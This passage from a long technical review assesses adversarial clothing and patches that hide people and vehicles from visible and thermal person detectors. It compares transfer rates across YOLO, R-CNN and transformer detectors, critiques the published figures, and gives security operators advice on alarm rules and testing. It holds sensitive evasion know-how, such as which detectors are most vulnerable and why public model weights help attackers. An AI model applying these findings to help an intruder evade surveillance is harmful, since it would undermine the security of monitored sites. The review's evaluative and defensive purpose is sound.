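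In their tests on vehicles, a color pattern optimized without a model of how its colors would look to a thermal camera hid 41.3 percent of vehicles from YOLOv5 in visible images but only 20.7 percent in thermal ones. With such a model, the rates were 69.2 and 73.8 percent. Single-color patches hid 4.6 to 10.9 percent in thermal images. A printed shirt would probably do worse than a pattern on a car, because the wearer's body warms the fabric from inside and the sun reaches only one side of it.

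### Thermal clothing made for YOLOv9

Zhu and colleagues' study of thermal clothing provides the most complete physical evidence on transfer between thermal detectors. Their clothing looks ordinary in visible light but shows an arrangement of cold areas in a thermal image. They optimized the arrangement against YOLOv9 and recorded 100 videos of volunteers who turned in place 3, 5 or 7 m from a thermal camera. The same volunteers wore ordinary clothing and clothing with the same number of cold areas at random positions. Each kind of clothing appears in a third of the 6,000 frames. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

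| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12 | 8.38 |
| Random layout | 26.53 | 23.03 |
| Optimized for YOLOv9 | 80.11 | 76.85 |

The random layout is a strong control because it has the same cold areas as the optimized clothing, so the difference of about 54 points comes from how those areas are arranged. The optimized pattern's success rate was lower on real clothing than the 86.38 percent measured in software, but its lead over the random layout, 48 points in software, did not shrink. By contrast, the printed visible-light patterns of Wu and colleagues became less effective at each step from software to real use.

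An earlier experiment by the same group also suggests that the arrangement of cold areas matters more than coldness itself. Clothing that blocked heat all over had only a weak effect on the detector, presumably because a uniformly cold torso still has the outline of a person.

Zhu and colleagues then tested the YOLOv9 clothing on detectors they had not used to make it. They also made a second garment with an ensemble attack on YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. The table gives ASR for six targets outside that ensemble. Cascade R-CNN is related to Faster R-CNN but refines its boxes in several stages, and DINO is a transformer-based successor to DETR.

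| Target | YOLOv9 pattern, software | YOLOv9 pattern, worn | Ensemble pattern, software | Ensemble pattern, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 53.96 | 46.29 | 78.13 | 65.16 |
| YOLOv8 | 58.36 | 50.11 | 80.28 | 68.33 |
| YOLO11 | 50.28 | 41.91 | 76.01 | 62.55 |
| Mask R-CNN | 43.36 | 39.22 | 72.57 | 68.04 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.06 | 31.06 | 70.35 | 59.73 |
| DINO | 26.27 | 18.55 | 70.49 | 57.29 |

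The clothing optimized for YOLOv9 works best on other YOLO versions, less well on the R-CNN models and worst on DINO, from which it hides 18.55 percent of people. But Zhu and colleagues report the random layout only for YOLOv9, so it is uncertain how much of the effect on the other detectors is transfer. The random layout hides about a quarter of people from YOLOv9. If it hides as many from DINO, the optimized clothing does worse on DINO than a random layout and has not transferred at all. If DINO is harder to fool and a random layout hides hardly anyone from it, much of the 18.55 percent is transfer. The software tests also lack random-layout results for the other detectors. In those tests, three other DETR-type detectors missed 27.51 to 30.83 percent of people, fewer than the 38.19 percent that YOLOv9 missed with a random layout.

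The ensemble results at least put an upper limit on the transfer ratio. The ensemble pattern hides 57.29 percent of people from DINO, and a pattern made for DINO should hide at least as many. Even if a random layout hid nobody, the ratio for the YOLOv9 clothing on DINO would be at most 18.55 / 57.29, or 0.32. The same calculation gives limits of 0.58 for Mask R-CNN and 0.73 for YOLOv8. If a random layout hid 25 percent of people from each detector, the limits would be 0.33 for Mask R-CNN, 0.58 for YOLOv8 and below zero for DINO.

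Success rates also fell more on some detectors than on others when the pattern was moved from software to real clothing. The worn YOLOv9 pattern kept about 91 percent of its software success rate on YOLOv9, 86 percent on YOLOv8 and 71 percent on DINO. A smaller margin below the confidence threshold would explain the larger drop on DINO.

The ensemble clothing did better on every target and tripled the physical success rate on DINO. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method can attack unseen models in the real world. None of the six targets was in the ensemble, but each is closely related to a model that was: YOLOv9 for the YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN for the two R-CNN models and Deformable DETR for DINO. The result therefore shows transfer only within detector families already represented in the ensemble.

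It is also unclear how much the combination contributed. The group reports no results for clothing made for Deformable DETR alone, and such clothing might have worked just as well on DINO. In visible-light studies, a good single surrogate sometimes matched or beat an ensemble.

### A universal thermal pattern on nine detectors

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, tested transfer between more thermal detectors, but only in software. They optimized one pattern of cold areas for use on many people and trained nine detectors on the same thermal dataset. Their search needs only a detector's scores, not its weights, so they call the attack black-box even when the surrogate and the target are the same model. They count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence for a previously detected person falls below 0.5.

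The full matrix has a pattern for each of the nine detectors. These three rows contain the results that matter most for transfer between families, in percent:

| Pattern made on | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | YOLOX | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 62.42 | 60.20 | 58.76 | 35.42 | 14.30 | 26.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.56 | 89.91 | 83.51 | 31.18 | 10.20 | 28.21 |
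| DETR | 72.22 | 80.00 | 90.00 | 57.89 | 20.20 | 42.86 |

Hu, Guo and colleagues conclude that patterns transfer well between convolutional detectors and poorly from convolutional detectors to transformers, while transfer from transformers to convolutional detectors "can be substantial". Their explanation is based on the transformer's use of the whole image, like the one proposed for visible patterns. The DETR row looks like strong support, since the DETR pattern beats YOLOv3's own pattern on YOLOv3 by almost 10 points.

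The success rates in the matrix suggest a different explanation. The researchers probably measured transfer only on people whom the pattern had already hidden from its surrogate, although the paper does not say so. The DETR pattern's success rate on DETR, 20.20 percent, corresponds to 20 of 99 people. Its rates on other detectors match much smaller groups, such as 13 of 18 people for YOLOv3, 16 of 20 for Faster R-CNN and 11 of 19 for YOLOX. Similarly, the YOLOv3 pattern's rate on YOLOv3, 62.42 percent, corresponds to 98 of 157 people, and its rates on the other detectors fit groups of at most 98.

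If that is right, the 72.22 percent for hiding people from YOLOv3 with the DETR pattern is a share of only about 18 people, who may have been easy to hide from any detector. Counting everyone, the DETR pattern hid about 13 of 99 people (13 percent) from both DETR and YOLOv3, and the YOLOv3 pattern hid about 14 of 157 (9 percent) from both. These shares leave out anyone hidden only from the detector the pattern was not trained on, so they are not full transfer rates. But the transformer surrogate no longer has a large advantage, so the matrix is not good evidence for one.

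The low rates on DETR are also hard to interpret as failed transfer, because even the pattern optimized for DETR hid only 20.20 percent of people from it. Transformers are not always this resistant. On LLVIP, a dataset of night scenes, patterns optimized for DETR and Deformable DETR hid 61.54 and 72.22 percent of people, respectively.

The comparison lacks a control pattern with the same area but an arbitrary layout. Such a control might do well, because simulating the pattern as hot instead of cold lowered its success rate on YOLOv3 only from 62.42 to 51.59 percent. Much of the effect may therefore come from interrupting the body's heat in any way.

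Another set of tests measured universality rather than transfer, by applying each pattern to new datasets without changing the detector. With YOLOv3, the pattern made on the original dataset worked nearly as well on LLVIP as one made on LLVIP itself, hiding 41.41 percent of people compared with 45.45 percent. With YOLOF, the original pattern hid only 36.63 percent, compared with 97.14 percent for the one made on LLVIP, so a pattern that works in new scenes on one detector may not do so on another.

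The physical test used only YOLOv3, the surrogate, at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 m. The overall white-box success rate was 92.59 percent, compared with 62.42 percent in software, although attacks usually succeed less often in physical tests. The results include no rate for the same clothing without the pattern, so the physical rate may be higher because the scenes were easier for the attacker.

### One pattern for visible and thermal images

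A system with visible and thermal cameras can run a separate detector on each image and raise an alarm if either finds a person, or it can feed both images into one network, called a fusion detector. Clothing designed to fool thermal detectors that looks ordinary in visible light does not disguise the wearer in the visible image. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) claims that physical attacks on one kind of image are ineffective against detectors that use both.

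Early cross-modal patterns relied on shape, because a shape can show up as both a color difference and a temperature difference. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) and its later version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), optimized a single shape that aimed to make a visible detector and a thermal detector both miss a pedestrian in the same scene. Later papers call the method UNIPatch. Long and colleagues object that methods of this type usually fit the shape to a single pair of images, so it fails on other targets and in other scenes.

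Success rates for each kind of image do not show how often both detectors miss. If the visible detector misses a share $a$ of targets and the thermal detector misses a share $b$, then

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both miss})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

In the vehicle tests of CDUPatch on YOLOv5, $a$ is 69.2 percent and $b$ is 73.8 percent, so the share of vehicles that both detectors miss is between 43.0 and 69.2 percent. The paper's headline rate for the same detector and dataset, 71.5 percent, is the average of $a$ and $b$. Its headline rate for YOLOv8, 65.2 percent, is also the average of the visible and thermal rates. If an alarm responds to either camera, these averages do not measure the share of targets that would escape it.

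Three newer methods provide transfer results, but all their transfer matrices come from software tests on vehicles.

| Method | Targets | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CDUPatch (2025) | Vehicles | Example photographs and effective ranges, no success rates |
| MEC-Patch (2026) | Vehicles | None, simulated scenes only |
| CamoShift (2026) | Vehicles, plus people in LLVIP | None reported |

Long and colleagues tested CDUPatch on YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and an R-CNN model. The patterns hid 57.5 to 70.4 percent of vehicles from the detector they were made for and 45.2 to 57.4 percent from the others, while random patches hid 2.4 to 11.2 percent. The text is inconsistent about whether the rows or the columns of the matrix are the surrogates. The transfer ratio averages about 0.76 either way, so this matters less here than it did for TriPatch. The random patches also varied in size and shape,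 so they are a looser control than patches of equal area.

The group filmed patterned vehicles from drones in the physical trial, which it described as a black-box transfer attack. The photographs show missed detections from many angles and at distances of 10 to 80 m. They show that physical transfer can happen, but not how often, because there is no count of all attempts.

Huang, Nie and colleagues found weaker transfer to the newest detector in their set. MEC-Patch patterns made on YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 or Faster R-CNN hid 36.3 to 40.6 percent of vehicles from YOLO11, compared with 73.6 percent for a pattern made on YOLO11. With their random patches as the control, the transfer ratios to YOLO11 are 0.48 to 0.54, and those from the four YOLO models to Faster R-CNN are 0.74 to 0.92. As with visible patterns in the AdvSerial tests, patterns made on older YOLO models transferred better to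 Faster R-CNN than to a later YOLO.

The MEC-Patch paper also reports higher success rates for its method than for CDUPatch on almost every detector. Its figures for CDUPatch, UNIPatch and random patches match those in the CDUPatch paper to the last decimal wherever both papers give one, so it does not provide an independent measurement of CDUPatch. Both papers describe patterns placed on vehicles but also list results on LLVIP, which Huang, Nie and colleagues describe as a pedestrian dataset, so those results are unsafe to use as evidence about people.

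CamoShift reaches the highest transfer rates by shifting the target slightly in the thermal image, which a worn pattern cannot do. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, combine this shift with a camouflage-like patch. Software cuts the target out of the thermal image, fills in the background and pastes the target back a short distance away, so the fusion detector receives visible and thermal images that no longer line up. The group argues that moving scenes can produce such mismatches when the two cameras expose at different times, but someone wearing a pattern cannot control the cameras' timing.

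The matrix covers YOLOv8 and two fusion detectors, C2Former and COMO. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the vehicle at neither its original position nor the shifted one. Success rates range from 59.26 to 91.26 percent, and the choice of surrogate makes little difference. COMO, for example, misses 59.26 percent of vehicles with the YOLOv8 attack, 63.95 percent with the C2Former attack and 64.23 percent with its own. One would expect this if much of the effect comes from the shift itself, which is a similar edit whichever detector guides it. In the group's component tests on COMO, adding the shift raised the success rate from 44.2 to 60.2 percent.

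A version without the shift or any thermal modeling still hid 32.3 percent of vehicles from COMO, compared with 3.28 percent for a random patch on the same dataset. A visible pattern can therefore impair a detector that fuses visible and thermal images, contrary to the broad claim that attacks on one kind of image are ineffective against such systems. Whether this also happens with people is unknown. A system that runs a separate detector on each camera and raises an alarm if either detects something would behave differently.

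The CamoShift paper's most useful results for person detection are its tests of older methods on LLVIP. The researchers made each pattern using COMO and tested it on all three detectors, so only the COMO results are white-box.

| Pattern made on COMO | YOLOv8 | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 4.02 | 3.76 | 7.22 |
| UNIPatch | 23.63 | 16.26 | 22.84 |
| CDUPatch | 18.07 | 31.34 | 24.29 |
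| CamoShift, with the thermal shift | 64.28 | 73.64 | 57.32 |

Without an edited thermal image, the patterns hide about 16 to 31 percent of people. CDUPatch works better on C2Former than on its own surrogate, so transfer alone does not explain the low rates. The rates are well below the 63.0 percent that Long and colleagues reported for CDUPatch on YOLOv8 with LLVIP, although that result was white-box and may be for vehicles rather than people. Zhu, Ming and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, but their figures for the older patterns are the closest available estimate of cross-modal transfer for people. These figures come from software tests, so they exclude the drop in effectiveness that a real garment would add.

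### Hot weather, distance and posture

A thermal pattern depends on temperature differences, which change with the weather. Zhu and colleagues note that above about 30 °C, the cold areas of their clothing approach the temperature of the body and the pattern no longer shows clearly. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at 34 °C radiates only about 4 percent more than one at 31 °C. Hot weather can also reduce the contrast between a person and the background, so tests need a control in which the person wears ordinary clothing under the same conditions.

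Outside such heat, the clothing worked fairly consistently against YOLOv9, its surrogate. It hid 78.08 percent of wearers in sunny weather, 75.83 percent in cloudy weather and 74.58 percent in fog. Over five hours of wear, the rate fell from 83.17 to 77.83 percent. The group did not repeat these tests on other detectors, where a smaller margin could make the same changes reduce the attack's success more.

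Huang, Nie and colleagues propose to avoid the dependence on temperature by using differences in emissivity. Their argument is that a change in temperature scales the radiation from every part of the pattern by the same factor, which preserves the relative contrast. This holds only if reflected heat is negligible. An opaque surface reflects more of its surroundings' radiation the less it emits, so with surroundings at a uniform temperature $T_{\text{env}}$ the difference between two areas of the pattern is

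$$\Delta j=(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)\,\sigma\,\big(T^4-T_{\text{env}}^4\big)$$

When the surface and its surroundings have the same temperature, the pattern vanishes. The group leaves out reflection because vehicles in use are usually warmer than their surroundings. Its simulations of deserts, snowfields and night streets therefore cannot show that the pattern would survive real changes in temperature.

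Distance also limits thermal patterns. Zhu and colleagues' clothing hid more than 78 percent of wearers from YOLOv9 between 3 and 8 m, but its effect dropped quickly beyond 8 m because the pattern became too small in the image. In the trial by Hu, Guo and colleagues, the success rate fell from 100 percent at 6 m to 85.29 percent at 8.4 m. Their camera produced images of only 384 by 288 pixels, so a sharper camera might keep the pattern clear enough to work at longer range. A perimeter camera that first sees people from much farther away could detect them before they reach the range where these patterns worked.

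The clothing works less well when the wearer's arms cover its cold areas. Standing wearers with their arms at their sides escaped YOLOv9 in 81.06 percent of cases, compared with 60.79 percent when they crossed their arms. For seated wearers, the rates were 77.51 and 56.19 percent. Tests in which volunteers only stand and turn therefore overestimate how well the clothing works on people who cross their arms or carry something in front of them.

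## What weak transfer means when the target model is unknown

Someone assessing a monitored site needs to know the chance that an intruder gets past the cameras without triggering an alarm. An attack success rate does not give this chance, which depends on what the attacker knows about the detector, how many frames show the intruder, and the rule that turns detections into an alarm.

### Three states of knowledge

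An attacker may know the exact model and its weights, only its family, or nothing about it. Two sets of software tests cover all three cases. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What the attacker knows | Cao and colleagues, range | Cao and colleagues, T-SEA average | AdvSerial, reported rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 24 to 80 | 51 | 90 |
| Family only | 23 to 72 | 45 | 8 to 87 |
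| Nothing, and the surrogate is from another family | 25 to 86 | 44 | 4 to 75 |

An attacker who knows nothing about the target model may still guess its family correctly, so the last row describes the case where the guess is wrong. Cao and colleagues tested patterns from T-SEA and from their own method, P3A, on six YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and SSD. They report PASR, which counts an image as a success if at least one person in it has no box touching them. By that measure, random patches succeeded in 16 to 23 percent of images. The AdvSerial column leaves out the unexplained 79 percent result on Faster R-CNN.

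The two groups' results differ greatly on how much safer a site is when the attacker doesn't know its detector. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, T-SEA's average falls only from 51 to 44 percent when the attacker guesses the wrong detector family, and the ranges overlap almost completely. In the AdvSerial tests, the same wrong guess can reduce a 90 percent success rate to that of a plain grey patch. An assessor therefore has no single reliable figure for an unknown detector.

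Knowing the exact model clearly helped in the one physical trial that covers all three states of knowledge. Zhu and colleagues' thermal clothing hid about 80 percent of wearers from its own surrogate, 42 to 50 percent from other YOLO versions, and 19 to 39 percent from other detector families. There is no comparable set of rates for printed patterns in visible light, where Bagley and colleagues found physical transfer too poor to report.

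### Why an average does not predict one attempt

Some detectors are much easier to fool than others, regardless of the surrogate. In Cao and colleagues' results, T-SEA patterns made on other detectors have an average success rate of 29 percent on YOLOv4 and 58 percent on YOLOv3-tiny, so the overall average of 44 percent is a poor estimate for either one.

Suppose a site could be running any of ten detectors, and a pattern hides its wearer 90 percent of the time from three of them and 5 percent of the time from the other seven. The average is 30.5 percent, but the site's actual risk is either 90 percent or 5 percent, so it is either almost unprotected or fairly safe from this pattern. Repeated attempts at the site face the same detector, so their success rate does not move towards the average.

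Adding cameras that run the same model helps less than the average suggests. Suppose the intruder passes two such cameras, and misses at the two are independent once the model is fixed. The chance of escaping both is then

$$0.3\times0.9^2+0.7\times0.05^2\approx 24.5\%$$

Squaring the average would give only 9.3 percent. This shortcut always understates the risk when detectors differ, because the average of the squares is then larger than the square of the average.

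Commercial image services also differ widely. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) used their own models to compute small changes to photographs, then sent the altered photographs to four cloud services. They used 180 combinations of settings on 200 photographs for each of two tasks, naming an object and classifying a face as male or female. The table gives the average error rates in percent. Google's service did not offer gender classification.

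| Service | Object not recognized | Woman classified as man | Man classified as woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The choice of service accounted for 64.5 percent of the variation in the object error rate, but only 15 and 35 percent in the two gender measures. Alibaba had the lowest error rate on objects and the highest on women's faces, so robustness on one task did not predict robustness on another. Mao and colleagues found that more accurate services were not always more robust. They warn against ranking the companies by these results, because they chose the object classes and matched the services' labels to them by hand.

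Mao and colleagues show that one undisclosed commercial model can be about three times as vulnerable as another to the same set of attacks. Their percentages do not apply to patterned clothing, because the researchers altered image files directly and tested classification rather than detection.

### From missed frames to a missed alarm

Suppose an intruder is in view for 50 frames and the detector misses the intruder in 90 percent of frames like these. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of no detection at all would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. If the detector always missed the intruder in either all 50 frames or none, the chance would be 90 percent. Neighboring frames look alike, so the real chance usually lies between these extremes.

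The next table gives the chance that the intruder is never detected. It adds a middle case, in which the frames fall into five groups of ten and the detector misses either all or none of the frames in each group.

| Miss rate per frame | Independent frames | Five groups of ten | All misses coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 59% | 90% |
| 64% | below 0.001% | 11% | 64% |
| 36% | below 0.001% | 0.6% | 36% |
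| 8% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 8% |

The lower three rates come from the AdvSerial tests: 64 percent for a person walking in the printed garment and, in simulation, 36 percent for YOLOv8n and 8 percent for YOLOv12n. In the middle case, reducing the miss rate per frame from 90 to 36 percent makes a person about a hundred times less likely to go undetected in every frame. Weak transfer therefore protects a site much better over a whole visit than in a single image, provided that the misses do not all coincide.

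The alarm rule can cancel much of that protection. Many operators would not want an alarm for every detection, because a shadow or an animal can cause a false detection. Suppose the system needs at least five detections in the 50 frames. With a 90 percent miss rate and independent frames, the chance of no alarm is 43 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if one detection is enough. An assessor who knows only the detector's miss rate cannot tell which of these figures applies.

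The order of the misses matters too. If a detector finds the intruder in 25 of 50 frames, and hits and misses alternate, a rule that requires three detections in a row never fires. If all the misses come in the first half of the visit, the same rule fires soon after the second half begins. A rule that fires on any detection works in both cases and fails only if the detector misses the intruder in every frame.

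Huang and colleagues tested AdvSerial at a simulated intersection with a camera 4.5 m above the ground, recording the longest unbroken run of missed frames in each sequence. On YOLOv2, apparently the pattern's own surrogate, the median was about 11 frames and the maximum about 29. At 25 frames per second, these runs would last about 0.4 and 1.2 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.4 m per second would cover about 0.6 and 1.6 m. A detector that checked every frame would therefore have found anyone who took several seconds to cross the view, but a rule that requires consecutive detections might still have failed.

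Long runs of misses can arise by chance, though the group treats these runs as evidence of sustained failure. With a 90 percent miss rate, 50 independent frames would usually contain a run of more than 11 misses. A tester needs the complete sequence of hits and misses, not just the longest run, to find out whether misses cluster at a site.

Huang and colleagues also tested trackers, which link a person's positions across frames. With AdvSerial, the longest loss of a person rose from 10 to 74 frames for DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 for ByteTrack, both of which rely on a detector's boxes. It stayed at 13 frames for QDTrack, which also uses earlier frames, and rose only from 6 to 8 for SiamRPN++, which follows a person by matching an earlier picture of them. A tracker like SiamRPN++ can keep following someone the detector loses, but something else has to find the person first, so it cannot replace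 the detector in an intruder alarm.

### Two detectors that can each raise an alarm

If two different detectors watch the same scene and either can raise an alarm, an intruder has to escape both. The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two separate rates, because every joint miss is also a miss by the better detector. In the simulated AdvSerial tests, YOLOv8n missed 36.19 percent of people and YOLOv10n missed 32.95 percent with the same pattern. Together they would have missed at most 32.95 percent. Adding YOLOv12n would have lowered that limit to 7.62 percent, its own miss rate.

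It is tempting to multiply the rates for YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n and expect a joint miss rate of about 12 percent. This is correct only if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{A misses})\times P(\text{B misses}\mid\text{A misses})$$

When a pattern transfers, B's miss rate among the people A missed can be much higher than its overall miss rate, because the pattern is likely to fool both detectors in the same frames, those where it is large, sharp and facing the camera. If B missed everyone A missed, the joint miss rate would equal A's and the second detector would add nothing.

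Difficult scenes can have the same effect without any pattern. In one of Huang and colleagues' weather simulations, the miss rate for people in ordinary clothing was 5.56 percent on a sunny day and 30.56 percent on a clear night. If darkness affects both detectors, their misses will tend to coincide at night. The only safe way to estimate the joint miss rate is to run both detectors on the same recordings and count the frames, or preferably the whole visits, in which neither finds the person. Huang and colleagues report each detector's rate separately, so their figures give an upper limit on the joint rate but not the rate itself.

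The benefit also depends on letting either detector raise the alarm. An operator might prefer to require a detection from both to reduce false alarms, but then the intruder escapes if either one misses. For YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n, that would put the miss rate between 36 and 69 percent, so the second detector would make the system no better and probably worse. Letting either detector raise the alarm adds the false alarms of one to those of the other, and an operator who raises the confidence thresholds to reduce them loses some of the protection.

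### Commercial products and real attackers

A search found no public tests of person-hiding patterns on commercial person-detection software or at a high-security site. Vendors or security agencies may have run such tests without publishing them. Several papers describe their tests in ways that make them sound closer to these settings than they are.

An assessor has to infer the risk to a commercial product from tests on public models. The AdvSerial trials used a commercial camera but ran public detectors on its video. Yan and colleagues did not name the system that their volunteers evaded. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes filming in an elevator, a street, a room and a shopping mall, but the detectors were research models that the group had fine-tuned. Mao and colleagues did test commercial services, though not for person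 detection.

There is also little record of real attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that practitioners have therefore given low priority to defenses against computed attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples. They also studied a security company's working detector for phishing websites, which was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined some of the others more closely, they found decades-old tricks.

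Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that an attacker chooses the method that works with the fewest resources, and a computed attack takes skill and time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with few attempts, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field. A working system can also have several layers. Facebook's spam filter, one of the group's case studies, combines learned models with other checks, and an attacker has to get past all of them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly point out that research often studies models in isolation, although in practice they are parts of larger systems.

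This evidence makes a patterned intruder less likely, but it is weaker for cameras than for websites. A phishing filter keeps a copy of pages it has trouble classifying, whereas a person the detector misses may leave no alert to review, so a successful attack could easily go unreported. The group's case studies also concern online systems, where an attacker can easily try again, rather than physical sites. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write that they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detection, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than new incident data.

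### Unreliable attacks and weak secrecy

Weak transfer makes an attempt risky for the attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the detector can't tell from published averages whether a pattern will work at a particular site, and one detection may be enough to bring a guard. Patterns also lose effectiveness when printed and filmed, which adds to the uncertainty. Even a 50 percent chance of success may be too low for an intruder who would face serious consequences for failing.

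The defender can't treat this as a guarantee, because the site's detector may be one of the vulnerable ones. An attacker may also accept a low success rate if failure has few consequences, such as when trying to avoid being counted in a public square. Over many such attempts, some would succeed even at a rate of a few percent.

Keeping the model's name secret adds little protection if the product runs a public model with its original weights. The attacker then has few candidates to consider, and a correct guess turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. A documentation page, a job advertisement or a software license could reveal the choice. The number of commercial products that use public weights is unknown, so an operator should ask the vendor. If the vendor trained the model on its own footage, secrecy may help more, though patterns have also worked on retrained detectors.

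For both reasons, a site's operators can count the attacker's uncertainty as an extra obstacle, but their security case should still hold if the attacker knows the exact model.

### Consequences for defenders

The strongest reason to use varied detectors is that they limit how often they all miss the same person. Two products with different brand names may run the same public model, so the operator should check that their architectures and training data differ. Adding a sensor that does not use images can lower the limit further, since a printed pattern has no obvious way to affect it.

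Varied viewpoints help for a similar reason. Huang and colleagues recommend combining evidence over longer periods and using cameras with overlapping views, so that one camera can see a person whom another misses. They did not test a complete system like this. The nearest experiment used Sparse4D-v3, a driving detector that combines several cameras and successive frames in one model. It missed 36.01 percent of targets even without a pattern, 36.21 percent with T-SEA and 65.84 percent with AdvSerial, so combining cameras and frames stopped only one of the two patterns.

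Their advice on mounting cameras is harder to accept. They write that downward angles steeper than 45 degrees give natural resistance to the attack, but in their own simulation AdvSerial succeeded almost every time at angles up to 60 degrees. Its success rate fell to about 57 percent only between 80 and 90 degrees, where a camera covers little ground.

Tests should include patterns made on several detector families, since Mao and colleagues found that no surrogate architecture was consistently the best against commercial services. Testing with only one pattern can also make software that looks for the patterns themselves seem more reliable than it is. For example, NAPGuard flagged 378 of 525 real photographs with the T-SEA pattern, but only one of 525 with AdvSerial.

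The test should measure alarms in the complete system, with the site's own thresholds, cameras and lighting, and should include the same walks in ordinary clothing. It also needs enough walks, because even if 20 independent walks with a pattern all set off the alarm, the chance of escaping detection could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Sixty walks without a failure would lower that limit to about 5 percent. Both limits apply only to the patterns and conditions tested.

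An operator should repeat the test after any change to the model, the thresholds or the alarm rule. A cloud provider may change the model without any action by the operator. Amazon, for example, told customers that its image service continues to learn from new data, according to Mao and colleagues. A contract that requires notice of model changes would let the operator know when the old test results no longer apply. Keeping the recordings from each test reduces the work of the next one, since the operator can run the new version on the same video before anyone repeats the walks.
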